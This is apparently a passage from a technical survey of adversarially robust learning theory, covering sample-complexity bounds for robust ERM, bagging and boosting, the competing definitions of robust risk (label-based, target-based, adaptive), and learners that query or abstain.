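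Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider such perturbation sets unlikely to occur in practice. For linear classifiers and balls of a fixed radius, they cite Cullina and colleagues' result that robust ERM succeeds with about as many examples as ordinary learning needs. Robust ERM also succeeds if no perturbation set has more than k members, because the VC dimension of the sets of robust errors is then at most about d log k. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network class of practical interest has a gap between proper and improper learning. So the counterexamples rule out a general guarantee for robust ERM, but they don't show that it fails for the networks people use.

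### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. Their learner combines many outputs of robust ERM by boosting, a method that builds an accurate vote out of mediocre classifiers:

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, proportional to d. This produces a finite list of classifiers.
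2. Replace each training example by all its perturbations, with the original label. There may be infinitely many, so keep only one from each group that all the listed classifiers treat alike.
3. Give the remaining points equal weights. Find a listed classifier that errs on less than a third of the total weight, increase the weights of the points it gets wrong, and repeat.
4. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every point. Their majority vote is then right on every perturbation of every training example.

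Step 3 always succeeds. For any weights, ordinary learning theory guarantees a small set of points such that every classifier in H that fits them errs on less than a third of the weight. These points are perturbations of a few training examples. The list contains the output of robust ERM on those examples, and this classifier fits all their perturbations, so it errs on less than a third of the weight.

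A vote that fits the training sample may still do badly on new inputs. Montasser and colleagues rule this out by sample compression. They thin the vote to a number of classifiers proportional to d\*, each of which came from a number of examples proportional to d, so k examples are enough to rebuild the vote, where k is proportional to d·d\*. There are at most mᵏ ways to choose k examples in order from m. A rebuilt classifier with a robust risk above ε gets all the other m − k examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). Unless m is small compared with k, it is therefore unlikely that any of the possible votes both fits the sample and has a high risk. The number of examples needed is, up to a logarithmic factor,

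d·d\*/ε + log(1/δ)/ε

Here d\* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers in H that give every possible combination of answers as the input varies. For linear classifiers, d\* is proportional to d, so the bound grows with d². In general, d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, so the worst-case bound was exponential in the VC dimension. For d = 10, d\* can reach 2,047 and d·d\* can reach 20,470. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the bound could be made linear, and suggested bagging as an improper method worth considering.

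### Bagging robust minimizers

Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the training set and takes a majority vote. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved in August 2026 that bagging robust ERM is enough. The algorithm picks a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs robust ERM on them. It repeats this a number of times that depends on d\* and outputs the majority vote. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's robust risk is at most

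C·(d + log(1/δ))/m

where C is a constant that does not depend on the class, the perturbation sets or the distribution. The number of examples needed is therefore linear in d, and d\* affects only the amount of computation.

The vote succeeds where a single minimizer fails because of the order in which things happen. The adversary chooses z after seeing the classifier, so it can exploit weak points that are peculiar to that classifier, like the scattered points in the 2019 construction. To defeat a vote, it needs a single z at which at least half of the voters are wrong. Write h_S for the output of robust ERM on a random training sample S. Montasser's proof compares the averages, over random examples (x, y), of two quantities:

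- Pr[ h_S(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ], which can remain large however many examples S contains
- max over z in U(x) of Pr[ h_S(z) ≠ y ], which falls roughly as d/m

To prove that the latter falls, let φ(x) be the z in U(x) at which the largest share of minimizers is wrong. The function φ depends on the distribution of minimizers but not on any particular training sample, so the inputs φ(x) and labels y define an ordinary learning problem without an adversary. Each minimizer fits its training examples throughout their perturbation sets, including at φ(x). Ordinary learning theory then bounds its average error on new inputs φ(x) by about d/m. Therefore, for most x, only a small share of the minimizers is wrong even at the most damaging z.

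This argument uses a fresh training sample for each voter, whereas bagging has to reuse one sample. Resampling works well enough because each example is missing from a resample with probability at least 1/e, about 37%, and the minimizers trained without that example can replace minimizers trained on fresh samples. Classical theory would leave a factor of log(m/d) in the bound. Montasser removes this factor with a recent, sharper result about ordinary learning.

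### Counting the errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri obtained the same rate independently and published their proof in September 2026, acknowledging that Montasser was slightly earlier. Their resampling method, which they call binomial bagging, is simpler and keeps each training example with probability 1/2. In its exact form, it runs robust ERM on all 2ᵐ subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote. This is far too slow to use, but it makes the proof short enough to give in full.

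The proof bounds the number of leave-one-out errors in any robustly realizable sample of m examples. Let q be the number of examples i for which the vote built from the other m − 1 examples has a robust error on example i. The claim is that q is at most 60d, however large m is.

For each failure i, we fix a perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) at which the vote is wrong and call it the witness. For each subset A of the sample, h_A is the classifier that robust ERM outputs on A.

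The vote that failed on example i came from the 2^(m−1) subsets that omit i. Since the majority was wrong at zᵢ, at least half of those subsets, and so at least a quarter of all 2ᵐ subsets, produced classifiers that were wrong there. Averaged over all subsets A, h_A is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the q witnesses.

An average of q/4 could not arise if almost all subsets had fewer than q/5 errors. Let g be the share of subsets with at least q/5 errors. No subset has more than q, so

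q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5

which gives g ≥ 1/16. At least one subset in sixteen therefore errs on at least a fifth of the witnesses.

**Few patterns of errors are possible.** Record the performance of h_A on the witnesses as a string of q entries, each right or wrong. In principle there are 2^q such strings. But all the classifiers belong to H, which has VC dimension d, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of strings that such a class can produce to (eq/d)^d, for q ≥ d ≥ 1. This number grows only as a power of q. The subsets with at least q/5 errors number at least 2ᵐ/16, and they share at most (eq/d)^d strings. Some single string with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

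2ᵐ / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

If a subset A contains example i, then h_A has no robust error on that example, because the sample is robustly realizable and robust ERM fits every example it is given. So h_A is correct at the witness zᵢ. Every subset that produces the string therefore omits all the examples whose witnesses are marked as wrong in the string. There are at least q/5 such examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets omit them all.

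Putting the lower and upper counts together gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d

The left-hand side grows exponentially in q and eventually overtakes the right. At q = 60d, the left-hand side is 4,096^d and the right-hand side is about 16 × 163^d. For d = 1 these are 4,096 and about 2,610, so the inequality is already false, and it stays false for larger q and d. Hence q is less than 60d. (If d = 0, H has only one classifier, which makes no errors.)

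The constant 60 is convenient rather than exact. For large d the inequality already fails at about q = 33d.

If the m examples are a random sample, then removing one and testing on it is equivalent to training on m − 1 examples and testing on a new one. The expected robust risk is therefore at most 60d/m. For d = 10 and m = 60,000, the bound is 1%, whatever the perturbation sets are.

A low expected risk still allows an occasional bad sample. To control the probability of one, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote from the first t examples for every t from m/4 to m − 1. They then take a majority vote over these votes. An existing technique for ordinary learning shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the separate votes is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/m. The final vote errs at a point z only if at least half of the separate votes do, so its robust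 risk is at most twice the average. The number of examples needed is therefore at most a constant times

(d + log(1/δ))/ε

Ordinary learning, the special case where U(x) contains only x, is known to need this many examples, up to a constant. No learner can improve on the rate for all perturbation sets and distributions, and in this sense an adversary increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. The argument uses robust realizability only to ensure that robust ERM fits every example it is given. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a different argument when no classifier in H is robust.

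Their counting argument also shows when a proper learner can succeed. If H has a finite projection number k, then for any vote among members of H, some member agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/k of the votes differ from it. A proper learner can use that member in place of the vote, and it needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The 2019 counterexample has no finite projection number. As its constructions get larger, the share of classifiers that differ from the majority approaches zero at every point, yet no member of H agrees with the majority everywhere.

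None of this has yet produced a better way to train networks. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether combining adversarially trained networks in a similar way would reduce the gap between training and test accuracy that Schmidt and colleagues observed.

### Why some distributions still need more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, which seems to contradict the 2026 results. In their setting, the input x has p coordinates, and the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input equals yv plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, where v is an unknown vector of length √p. The coordinates of v therefore have a typical size of 1, and the noise is much larger, with σ equal to a small constant times p^(1/4).

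One example is enough to achieve a standard risk of at most 1%. The learner sets w = yx and labels a new input by the sign of its inner product with w. The noise is much larger than the signal in any single coordinate, but over all p coordinates the signals add up to about p and the noise terms largely cancel.

An adversary that can change every coordinate by up to r can lower the score by r times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. If the learner uses one example, these coordinates are mostly noise, of size about p^(1/4), so the adversary can lower the score by about r·p^(5/4). This exceeds the signal of p when r is larger than about p^(−1/4). If the learner averages m examples, the noise in w shrinks by a factor of √m, and the classifier becomes robust when m reaches about r²√p.

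Schmidt and colleagues prove that this is enough, up to a constant, for r up to 1/4. They also prove that no algorithm does much better. With fewer than a constant times r²√p/log p examples, every learner has an expected robust risk of at least (1 − 1/p)/2, about as bad as guessing. This lower bound also applies to improper learners, including bagging.

The results are compatible because the 2026 bounds have to hold for every distribution. The linear classifiers in this problem have VC dimension p, so for a fixed ε the general bound is proportional to p, with or without an adversary. The Gaussian data are much easier than the worst case. They need one example in ordinary learning and on the order of √p in robust learning, and both numbers are below p. With 10,000 coordinates, the general bound is proportional to 10,000, while the robust requirement for this distribution is proportional to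 100r². An adversary can therefore make an easy distribution harder without making the hardest one any harder. (The Gaussians overlap slightly, so robust realizability holds only approximately here, but the lowest possible robust risk shrinks so fast as p grows that the comparison is unaffected.)

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on what kind of classifier the learner may output. Schmidt and colleagues consider a similar problem in which every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the corresponding coordinate of yv slightly more often than not. A learner that may output only linear classifiers again needs many more examples for robustness. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, the rounding undoes any small change, and one example is again enough. MNIST images resemble this problem because most of their pixels are nearly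 black or white. Adding a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known on MNIST for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training examples than accuracy under attack did.

### Learning with tolerance

Before 2026, the main way to avoid the exponential bound was to weaken the learner's guarantee slightly. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, point out that people rarely know exactly how large a perturbation to guard against. If the radius r is somewhat arbitrary, there is little reason to require the learner to match the best classifier for exactly that radius. Their learner faces an adversary of radius r, but its robust risk need only come within ε of the lowest risk that H achieves against an adversary of radius (1 + γ)r. The realizable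 version assumes that some classifier in H has zero robust risk at the larger radius. In the example of the interval with a gap between 0.4 and 0.6, where the adversary's reach is 0.05, this assumption holds for any γ below 1.

One learner trains an ordinary classifier on randomly perturbed inputs and then smooths it, much as in randomized smoothing. The first guarantees of this kind for it relied on tolerance. Ashtiani and colleagues show that it can fail without tolerance. Even with tolerance, the number of examples it needs is linear in d but exponential in the number of coordinates p, which rules it out for images. In the same paper, they replace the exponential with a factor of p·log(1 + 1/γ), but this requires a complicated compression method. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) extends bounds of this type from spaces of limited dimension to arbitrary metric spaces.

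The 2025 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues gives a much simpler learner for the realizable case. It runs robust ERM once, at the larger radius, then replaces the answer at each point with the majority answer within a distance of γr. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within r of x, the original classifier must be wrong on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z, which lies within (1 + γ)r of x. Smoothing therefore removes errors at scattered points, like those in the 2019 counterexample. If an error remains after smoothing, the original classifier's errors fill at least a fixed fraction of the larger ball, so a finite set of test points in each ball is enough to detect them. This effectively reduces the problem to one with finite perturbation sets, where robust ERM is known to work.

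Montasser's bound on the number of examples is proportional to d/ε. It does not depend on p or γ and requires no tolerance. The best earlier tolerant bound was, up to logarithmic factors, proportional to d·(log d + p·log(1 + 1/γ))/ε. For a CIFAR-10 image (p = 3,072 coordinates) with γ = 0.1, the term p·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400.

Tolerance still allows a simpler learner, which runs robust ERM once and smooths the result instead of taking a vote over many runs. However, Ashtiani and colleagues proved in 2025 that some classes of VC dimension 1 have no successful proper learner, even with tolerance and ordinary balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a tolerant form of robust ERM works without smoothing if the class is regular. Roughly, this means that for each classifier in the class, every point lies in some ball of fixed size on which the classifier gives a single answer. This condition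 excludes the isolated wrong answers on which the 2019 counterexample depends.

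## Comparing with the target concept

Under the target-based definition, every adversarial example is a real mistake, because h(z) must differ from the true label of z. Neither of the other definitions guarantees this. A learner that recovers the target concept has a risk of 0 for every distribution and every choice of perturbation sets. Diochnos and colleagues allow that the other definitions may serve as estimates when nobody knows the true label of z, but treat defining an error and estimating its frequency as separate tasks.

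Parity functions give the sharpest contrast with the label-based definition. As explained earlier, flipping a single bit is enough to give the true parity function a label-based risk of 1, while a constant classifier has a risk of only 1/2. Yet parities are easy to learn, because each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record which bits count. Under the uniform distribution, n + 10 random examples determine all n unknowns with probability above 99.9%, so 110 examples are enough for strings of 100 bits. The learner then has the target, whose standard and target-based risks are both 0. A learner that minimized the label-based risk would choose a constant classifier over the target.

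Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the target-based definition partly because of such cases. They also consider larger budgets for the adversary. An adversary that may flip every bit can turn any input into any other, so only a constant classifier can have a label-based risk of 0. Against the same adversary, a target-based risk of 0 requires h to equal c everywhere. This is demanding, but a learner can achieve it without ignoring the labels.

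### A rule with eighty unnecessary bits

Monotone conjunctions show how far the definitions can diverge for a rule that an ordinary algorithm produces. In this example, the inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and the target labels a string 1 only if 20 particular bits are all 1. The standard algorithm starts with a rule that requires all 100 bits to be 1 and drops any bit that is 0 in an example labeled 1. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on 7,232 examples, which by general theory is enough for a standard risk of at most 1% with 95% confidence under any distribution. But only about one random string in a million has label 1, so the sample almost always contains none and the algorithm returns its initial rule unchanged.

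This rule is very accurate. If h and c share m bits, h lacks u of the target's bits and h has w bits that the target lacks, then the standard risk under the uniform distribution is

(2ʷ + 2ᵘ − 2) / 2^(m+u+w)

Here m = 20, u = 0 and w = 80, which gives about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million.

To change the rule's prediction, the adversary usually has to turn every 0 in the string into a 1, which takes 50 flips on average. To cause a mistake, it only has to reach a string that satisfies the target but not the rule. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average number of flips this takes is at most one more than the length of the shorter conjunction, so at most 21 here. A direct count gives 10, because on average 10 of the target's 20 bits are 0 and the adversary has to flip only those. If the other 80 bits are all 1, it also has to flip one of them.

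The table compares this rule with the target and with a rule that uses only eight of the target's bits. Diochnos and colleagues also tested an algorithm that stops at eight bits when the permitted error is 1%.

| Classifier | Standard risk | Average flips, prediction change | Average flips, label-based | Average flips, target-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 bits | 0.000001 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
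| The target (20 bits) | 0 | 10 | 10 | infinite |
| Eight of the target's bits | 0.004 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The prediction-change definition makes the 100-bit rule look five times as robust as it really is. The label-based column is no more accurate, because almost every string has label 0 and the adversary again has to make the rule output 1. For the eight-bit rule, all the definitions give about 4, so how much they disagree depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the problem.

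Label-based and target-based risk rank the target and the constant classifier that always answers 0 in opposite orders. If the adversary may flip ten bits, it can turn 59% of inputs into strings that satisfy the target. The label-based risk is then 0.59 for the target and one in a million for the constant classifier, whereas the target-based risk is 0 for the target and 0.59 for the constant classifier.

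The right ranking depends on what the label describes. Suppose the bits are boxes on a form, the form is complete if 20 required boxes are ticked, and somebody adds the missing ticks. If the label describes whether the form is complete now, the correct answer has changed to yes, and the constant is wrong. If the added ticks are forgeries and the label describes the form the applicant originally submitted, the correct answer is still no. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) similarly suggest that the label-based risk may suit problems with a wide margin between the classes, while the target-based risk may suit those where much of the probability lies near the boundary.

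### How far an error region spreads

Fawzi and colleagues' theorem in the section on prediction change shows that small perturbations change most predictions, but not that the new predictions are wrong. Diochnos and colleagues prove a similar limit for actual mistakes when the inputs are random strings of n bits. If a classifier has a standard risk of 1%, an adversary that may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise its error to 50%. This holds for any target, classifier and learning algorithm. For strings of 10,000 bits, about 117 flips are enough, or just over 1% of the string.

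The proof uses the error region, the set of strings on which h and c disagree. With r flips, the adversary can cause a mistake on every string within r flips of that region. By a classical isoperimetric inequality, the regions that spread most slowly are Hamming balls, each consisting of all strings within a given number of flips of some centre, so it is enough to calculate how fast a ball spreads.

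The ball of radius k centred on the string of zeros contains all strings with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random string is approximately normal for large n, with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. A ball that contains 1% of all strings therefore ends 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, at k = n/2 − 1.163√n. Each extra flip raises k by one, so after 1.163√n flips the ball reaches the mean and contains half of all strings. After twice as many flips, it contains 99%.

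The constant 1.17 applies for large n. Diochnos and colleagues also prove a bound of 1.52√n that holds for every n. Making the classifier more accurate increases the number of flips the adversary needs, but only slowly. With a standard risk of one in a million, the edge of the ball starts 4.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the adversary needs about 2.4√n flips. Reducing the error by a factor of 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of flips. The bound does not apply to the target concept because its error region is empty.

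Real classifiers may be less robust than the bound suggests, because it describes the most favourable shape of error region. For n = 100 and a standard risk of one in a million, the version of the bound that holds for every n implies that the error must reach 50% by about 26 flips, while the error of the 100-bit conjunction passes 50% at ten flips. However, the theorem assumes uniformly distributed bits, and Diochnos and colleagues say that neither their bound nor any other proved by 2018 covers distributions of images.

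### Two targets that no sample can separate

A learner that must match the target on altered inputs needs information about inputs that the distribution may never produce. Gourdeau and colleagues use a very small case to show that random examples may not contain this information.

A dictator is a function that returns the bit at a fixed position in its input. Let c₁ return the first bit and c₂ the second. In the data, the first two bits are always equal, and the bits are otherwise random. c₁ and c₂ therefore give every example the same label, so a sample of any size looks the same whichever is the target.

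Now let the adversary flip the first bit of an input x. In the resulting string z, the first two bits differ, so c₁(z) and c₂(z) differ too. Whatever h answers at z, it disagrees with one of the dictators. This holds for every x, so

target-based risk of h against c₁ + target-based risk of h against c₂ ≥ 1

Choosing h based on the sample does not help the learner, because the sample is equally likely under both targets. For at least one target, the learner's expected target-based risk is at least 1/2. Its standard risk may still be 0, since both dictators label every unaltered input correctly.

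The same idea works for almost any class. Suppose a class contains c₁ and c₂, which agree on some string and disagree on another. Flip bits one at a time to get from the first string to the second. At some step, we move from a string z on which c₁ and c₂ agree to a neighbour z′ on which they disagree. If the data consist only of copies of z, the learner cannot tell which function is the target, and the adversary can always move z to z′. The learner's hypothesis h therefore has a target-based risk of 1 against one of the two functions, whatever its value at z′.

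Gourdeau and colleagues prove a stronger version in which every string has positive probability. The bits that c₁ or c₂ depends on match those of z with probability extremely close to 1, so a sample of reasonable size is likely to contain only strings on which the functions agree. A large enough sample would distinguish them, but its size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n.

They prove that a learner can achieve a low target-based risk for all distributions, with a number of examples polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, only if the class is trivial. A trivial class contains, for each n, at most two functions, and if there are two, they disagree on every string, so one example is enough to identify the target. The theorem holds even if the adversary flips only one bit and the learner is improper and has unlimited computing power. Ordinary learning does not have this limitation, since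 7,232 examples were enough to learn monotone conjunctions on 100 bits for every distribution.

### Why the label-based theorems stand

The learners in the previous section work for every distribution, and the number of examples they need grows only in proportion to d. They do not contradict the impossibility theorem because they assume robust realizability, while the theorem's proof requires a target that violates this assumption.

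To see why, suppose that c₁ and c₂ both have a label-based risk of 0. For almost every example (x, y), both functions output y throughout U(x), so they agree everywhere the adversary can reach from x. Two targets that agree on the data but differ within the adversary's reach therefore cannot both have a label-based risk of 0. In the example with repeated copies of z, the functions agree at z and disagree at z′, so exactly one of them changes its output when the adversary moves z to z′. If the target is the robust classifier h\*, robust realizability rules that function out. The target is then the other function, and a learner that knows the assumption can choose it without seeing any label for z′.

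The realizability assumption fails for the dictators. The adversary can change either dictator's output by flipping the bit it depends on, so both have a label-based risk of 1. The pairing argument used earlier for parities shows that no classifier has a label-based risk below 1/2, since the adversary can turn a string starting with 00 and its partner starting with 11 into the same string.

Taking h\* as the target is a further assumption, as the interval with a gap showed. If it is false, a robust classifier can misclassify at least one allowed perturbation of every input. For example, suppose that the first three bits of every input are always equal, that the true label of any string is its first bit, and that an adversary can flip one bit. No single flip changes the majority vote of the first three bits, but flipping the first bit changes the true label, so the majority vote has a label-based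 risk of 0 and a target-based risk of 1.

Getting the target-based guarantee without this assumption requires restricting the distribution, giving the learner more information than random labelled examples, or letting it decline to answer. All three options still assume target realizability, because the definition compares the learner's predictions with those of a target function.

### Restricting the distribution

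The hard distributions concentrate on a few strings, and the learner almost never sees those strings' neighbours. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore consider log-Lipschitz distributions, in which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. Under log-Lipschitz distributions, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn monotone conjunctions robustly if the adversary's budget of bit flips grows no faster than log n, but not if it grows faster.

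Below the threshold, the learner is the standard algorithm from the 100-bit example, with a larger sample. If the target is short, at most a constant times log n bits for a fixed ε, strings with label 1 are common enough for the algorithm to see many of them. It then removes every unnecessary bit and recovers the target exactly, so the target-based risk is 0. If the target is longer, the learned rule may keep many unnecessary bits, but a typical string has so many zeros among the target's bits that log n flips cannot satisfy the target. The learned rule contains all the target's bits, so the adversary cannot satisfy it either, and both functions output 0 on every string the adversary can reach.

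Above the threshold, the adversary can reach strings that satisfy the target even though the training sample probably contains none. Let c₁ and c₂ be conjunctions on 100-bit strings, each of 20 bits, with no bits in common. A sample of 360,000 random strings has an even chance of containing none that satisfies either conjunction. In that case, every label in the sample is 0, whichever conjunction is the target. By flipping at most ten bits, the adversary can turn more than half of all inputs into strings that satisfy c₂ but not c₁. The learner's expected target-based risk is therefore above 0.14 for at least one of the two targets.

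In general, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the adversary's budget. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution require at least 2^(κρ) examples against ρ flips, for any constant κ below 2 and large enough n. For κ = 1.7, the argument applies to a budget of six flips, and at 20 flips the bound is about 17 billion examples, while ordinary learning needs a number proportional to n. An earlier bound by Diochnos and colleagues grew as 2^(cρ²/n) for a constant c, so it was trivial until the budget reached about √n.

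The lower bound also applies to every larger class, including linear classifiers and decision lists. A k-decision list is a chain of rules that each check at most k bits and either give an answer or pass the string to the next rule. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that these lists are also learnable against log n flips under log-Lipschitz distributions with a polynomial number of examples. They use an ordinary learner that aims for a standard risk much smaller than ε. They break the error region into many simple formulas and show that, if each is initially improbable enough, log n flips cannot raise their total probability above ε.

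The bound on sample size is polynomial rather than exponential, but the power of 1/ε in it is of order 8ᵏ(1 + α)^(2k²), which is 16,384 for k = 2 and the uniform distribution. Nobody could collect a sample as large as this bound. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether a learner designed for robustness could do much better. They also leave open whether every ordinary learner that needs only polynomially many examples automatically withstands log n flips under the uniform distribution. Results for every class studied by 2022 suggested that it does, but the question remained open for linear classifiers.

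### Asking about altered inputs

The dictators are indistinguishable only because nobody labels a string whose first two bits differ, and one such label would distinguish them. A learner with membership queries can request the true label of any input, which removes the difficulty for some classes. To learn a monotone conjunction, it starts from the string of all ones, which always has label 1, and queries the strings obtained by changing a single bit to 0. The label changes exactly when the target requires that bit. For 100 bits, 100 queries recover the target, and the learner's target-based risk is then 0 for every distribution and every budget. Parities can also be learned with one query per bit.

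The queries may be impossible to answer in practice. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang asked people to label images of handwritten characters that a learning algorithm had generated. Many of the images looked meaningless to the labellers. Local membership queries, which Awasthi and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoid such inputs by letting the learner ask only about points near its training examples.

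For the dictators, a single local query is enough. For general conjunctions, in which some bits must be 1 and others must be 0, Gourdeau and colleagues show that local queries do not change the logarithmic threshold under the uniform distribution. A conjunction of 2ρ bits is satisfied by only one of the 2^(2ρ) settings of those bits, and each label of 0 rules out only one setting. After 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, the learner still has at least a one-in-four chance of having seen only zeros, which leaves many possible targets. For ρ = 20 flips, this is about a million examples and half a million queries. Letting the learner query more distant points does not help, because each query still tests only one setting.

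Gourdeau and colleagues therefore propose a stronger question, the local equivalence query. The learner submits a classifier h and a training input x. If h matches the target everywhere within distance λ of x, the learner is told so. Otherwise, it receives a counterexample z within that distance on which h and the target differ, which also reveals the true label of z.

The distance λ has to be at least the adversary's budget ρ. Suppose it is smaller and every input is the string of zeros. Consider two possible targets, one that is 1 exactly when the first ρ bits are all 1, and another that is 1 exactly when the first ρ + 1 bits are. Both are 0 everywhere within distance λ of the input, so no query can distinguish them, but they differ on the string the adversary produces by flipping the first ρ bits.

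If λ equals ρ, each query gives the exact target-based loss on a training input. The learner can then correct h until this loss is zero on the whole sample, which is robust ERM for the target-based definition. Since the target has no loss on any input, target realizability guarantees that the class contains a hypothesis with zero loss, as robust realizability does for the label-based definition.

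For a finite class H, the number of examples needed follows from a short calculation. A classifier with a target-based risk above ε has no loss on m random inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding these probabilities over all of H shows that

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples are enough for every distribution. Neither the adversary's budget nor the position of the labels' boundary appears in the formula.

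Learning conjunctions also takes few queries. The learner starts with a rule that contains every possible condition, both "this bit is 1" and "this bit is 0" for all n bits, so the rule always outputs 0. Each counterexample is a string with true label 1 that the rule labels 0, so the learner can delete at least one condition that the string violates. The learner never deletes the target's conditions, and once the rule matches the target around some training input, later deletions preserve the match. The learner therefore makes at most m + 2n queries. For 100 bits, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 11,300 examples and 11,500 queries, even against 20 bit flips.

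For classifiers on real numbers, the learner may need infinitely many queries. With a threshold on a line, the counterexamples can get ever closer to the boundary, each correcting the learner's threshold by less than the last. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore limit the adversary's precision. A counterexample z counts only if h and c are each constant within some distance τ of z and give different answers there. On the interval from 0 to 1 with τ = 0.001, a suitable learner makes at most eight mistakes. Linear classifiers in n dimensions are learnable against such an adversary with on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples. If all inputs and their perturbations lie within distance B of the origin, the learner needs at most about B²/τ² queries per example. The restriction can also remove the problem entirely. For parities, every string has neighbours with the opposite label, so an adversary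 with a precision of one bit or coarser can never produce a counterexample.

All these guarantees depend on someone who can answer the queries. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest using an attack that finds genuine mistakes, which would make the procedure a form of adversarial training. An attack given only h and y can find changes in prediction, but to identify a genuine mistake near the boundary it also needs the true label of z. Where small changes never alter the label, y is also the true label of z, so the learner can do without queries. Queries are most useful where the label does change, but people may also find them hardest to answer there.

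### Declining to answer

A learner that may abstain can avoid mistakes without asking about altered inputs. It keeps every classifier in H that fits all the labels in the sample. It answers on a new input z only if all these classifiers agree on z, and otherwise abstains. Under target realizability, the target is one of these classifiers, so any answer equals c(z), however far the adversary has moved the input. No learner with the same guarantee can answer on more inputs, because wherever two remaining classifiers disagree, either could be the target. Balcan and colleagues analyse learners built on this principle and prove favourable guarantees for linear classifiers when the data follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian.

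With the dictators, this learner answers correctly on every unaltered input and abstains whenever the first two bits differ. The adversary can make it abstain on any input but never answer wrongly. The data never contain strings whose first two bits differ, so each abstention also proves that someone has altered the input.

Suppose that inputs lie on the unit interval, the boundary is at 0.5, and the training examples nearest to it are at 0.49 and 0.51. The learner abstains between them. An adversary that can move inputs by 0.05 can force an abstention on any input between 0.44 and 0.56, which is 12% of inputs. More data brings this share down towards 10% but never below it, because some gap between the nearest examples always remains. If the learner had instead placed a threshold anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51 except exactly at 0.5, the adversary could have forced mistakes on 10% to 11%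 of inputs. Abstaining avoids those mistakes, but the adversary can force abstentions on slightly more inputs.

The exchange can be much worse, as it is for the earlier 20-bit target when all 7,232 strings in the sample have label 0. To answer 0 on a new string z, the learner has to rule out the conjunction that requires exactly the bits that are 1 in z, which it can do only if some training string has a 1 in all those places. The probability of this is about two in a billion for a random z. The learner therefore abstains on almost every input, including unaltered ones, even though always answering 0 would be wrong only once in a million. If it can also make the 100 membership queries, it can rule out every conjunction except the target, so it never has to abstain.

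## Letting the protected region depend on where the true label changes

The definitions so far take the perturbation sets as given, and these are usually balls of the same radius around every input. Some researchers think the single radius is the mistake. They propose that a classifier should keep the same answer around an input only as far as the best possible classifier does.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue for letting the protected region vary in this way with an example of four points in the plane. The points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) have label 0, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) have label 1. The left-hand pair is 0.2 apart, so no classifier can be robust at all four points with a radius above 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 passes within 0.1 of (1, 0.9), whereas a boundary that sloped upwards could stay about half a unit away from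 both right-hand points. Both boundaries have a label-based risk of 0 at a radius of 0.1, so minimizing this risk does not favour the sloping one.

A radius that is even slightly too large can do more harm. The label-based risk may then be lower for a constant classifier than for one that labels every input correctly, as with parity functions.

### The adaptive robust loss

The Bayes classifier for a data distribution gives each input its more probable label, so no classifier has a lower standard risk. The distribution does not determine the classifier's labels for inputs that never occur. Chowdhury and Urner assign each such input the Bayes label of the nearest inputs that do occur, and call the result the margin-canonical Bayes classifier. For the interval with no data between 0.4 and 0.6, its boundary is at the midpoint of the gap, 0.5.

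The adaptive robust loss uses the largest ball around x on which the margin-canonical classifier assigns a single label. A classifier h has a loss of 1 at (x, y) if h(x) differs from y or if h assigns more than one label inside that ball, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The margin-canonical classifier assigns only one label inside each of these balls, so its adaptive robust risk equals its standard risk.

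In the original interval example, without the gap, the target is the margin-canonical classifier, so it has no robust error, whereas its label-based risk was 0.10. However, the exact loss heavily penalizes small errors in the threshold. The ball around every input above 0.5 extends down to 0.5, so a classifier with its threshold at 0.52 fails on all of these inputs. Its adaptive robust risk is 0.50, the same as that of the classifier that always predicts 0.

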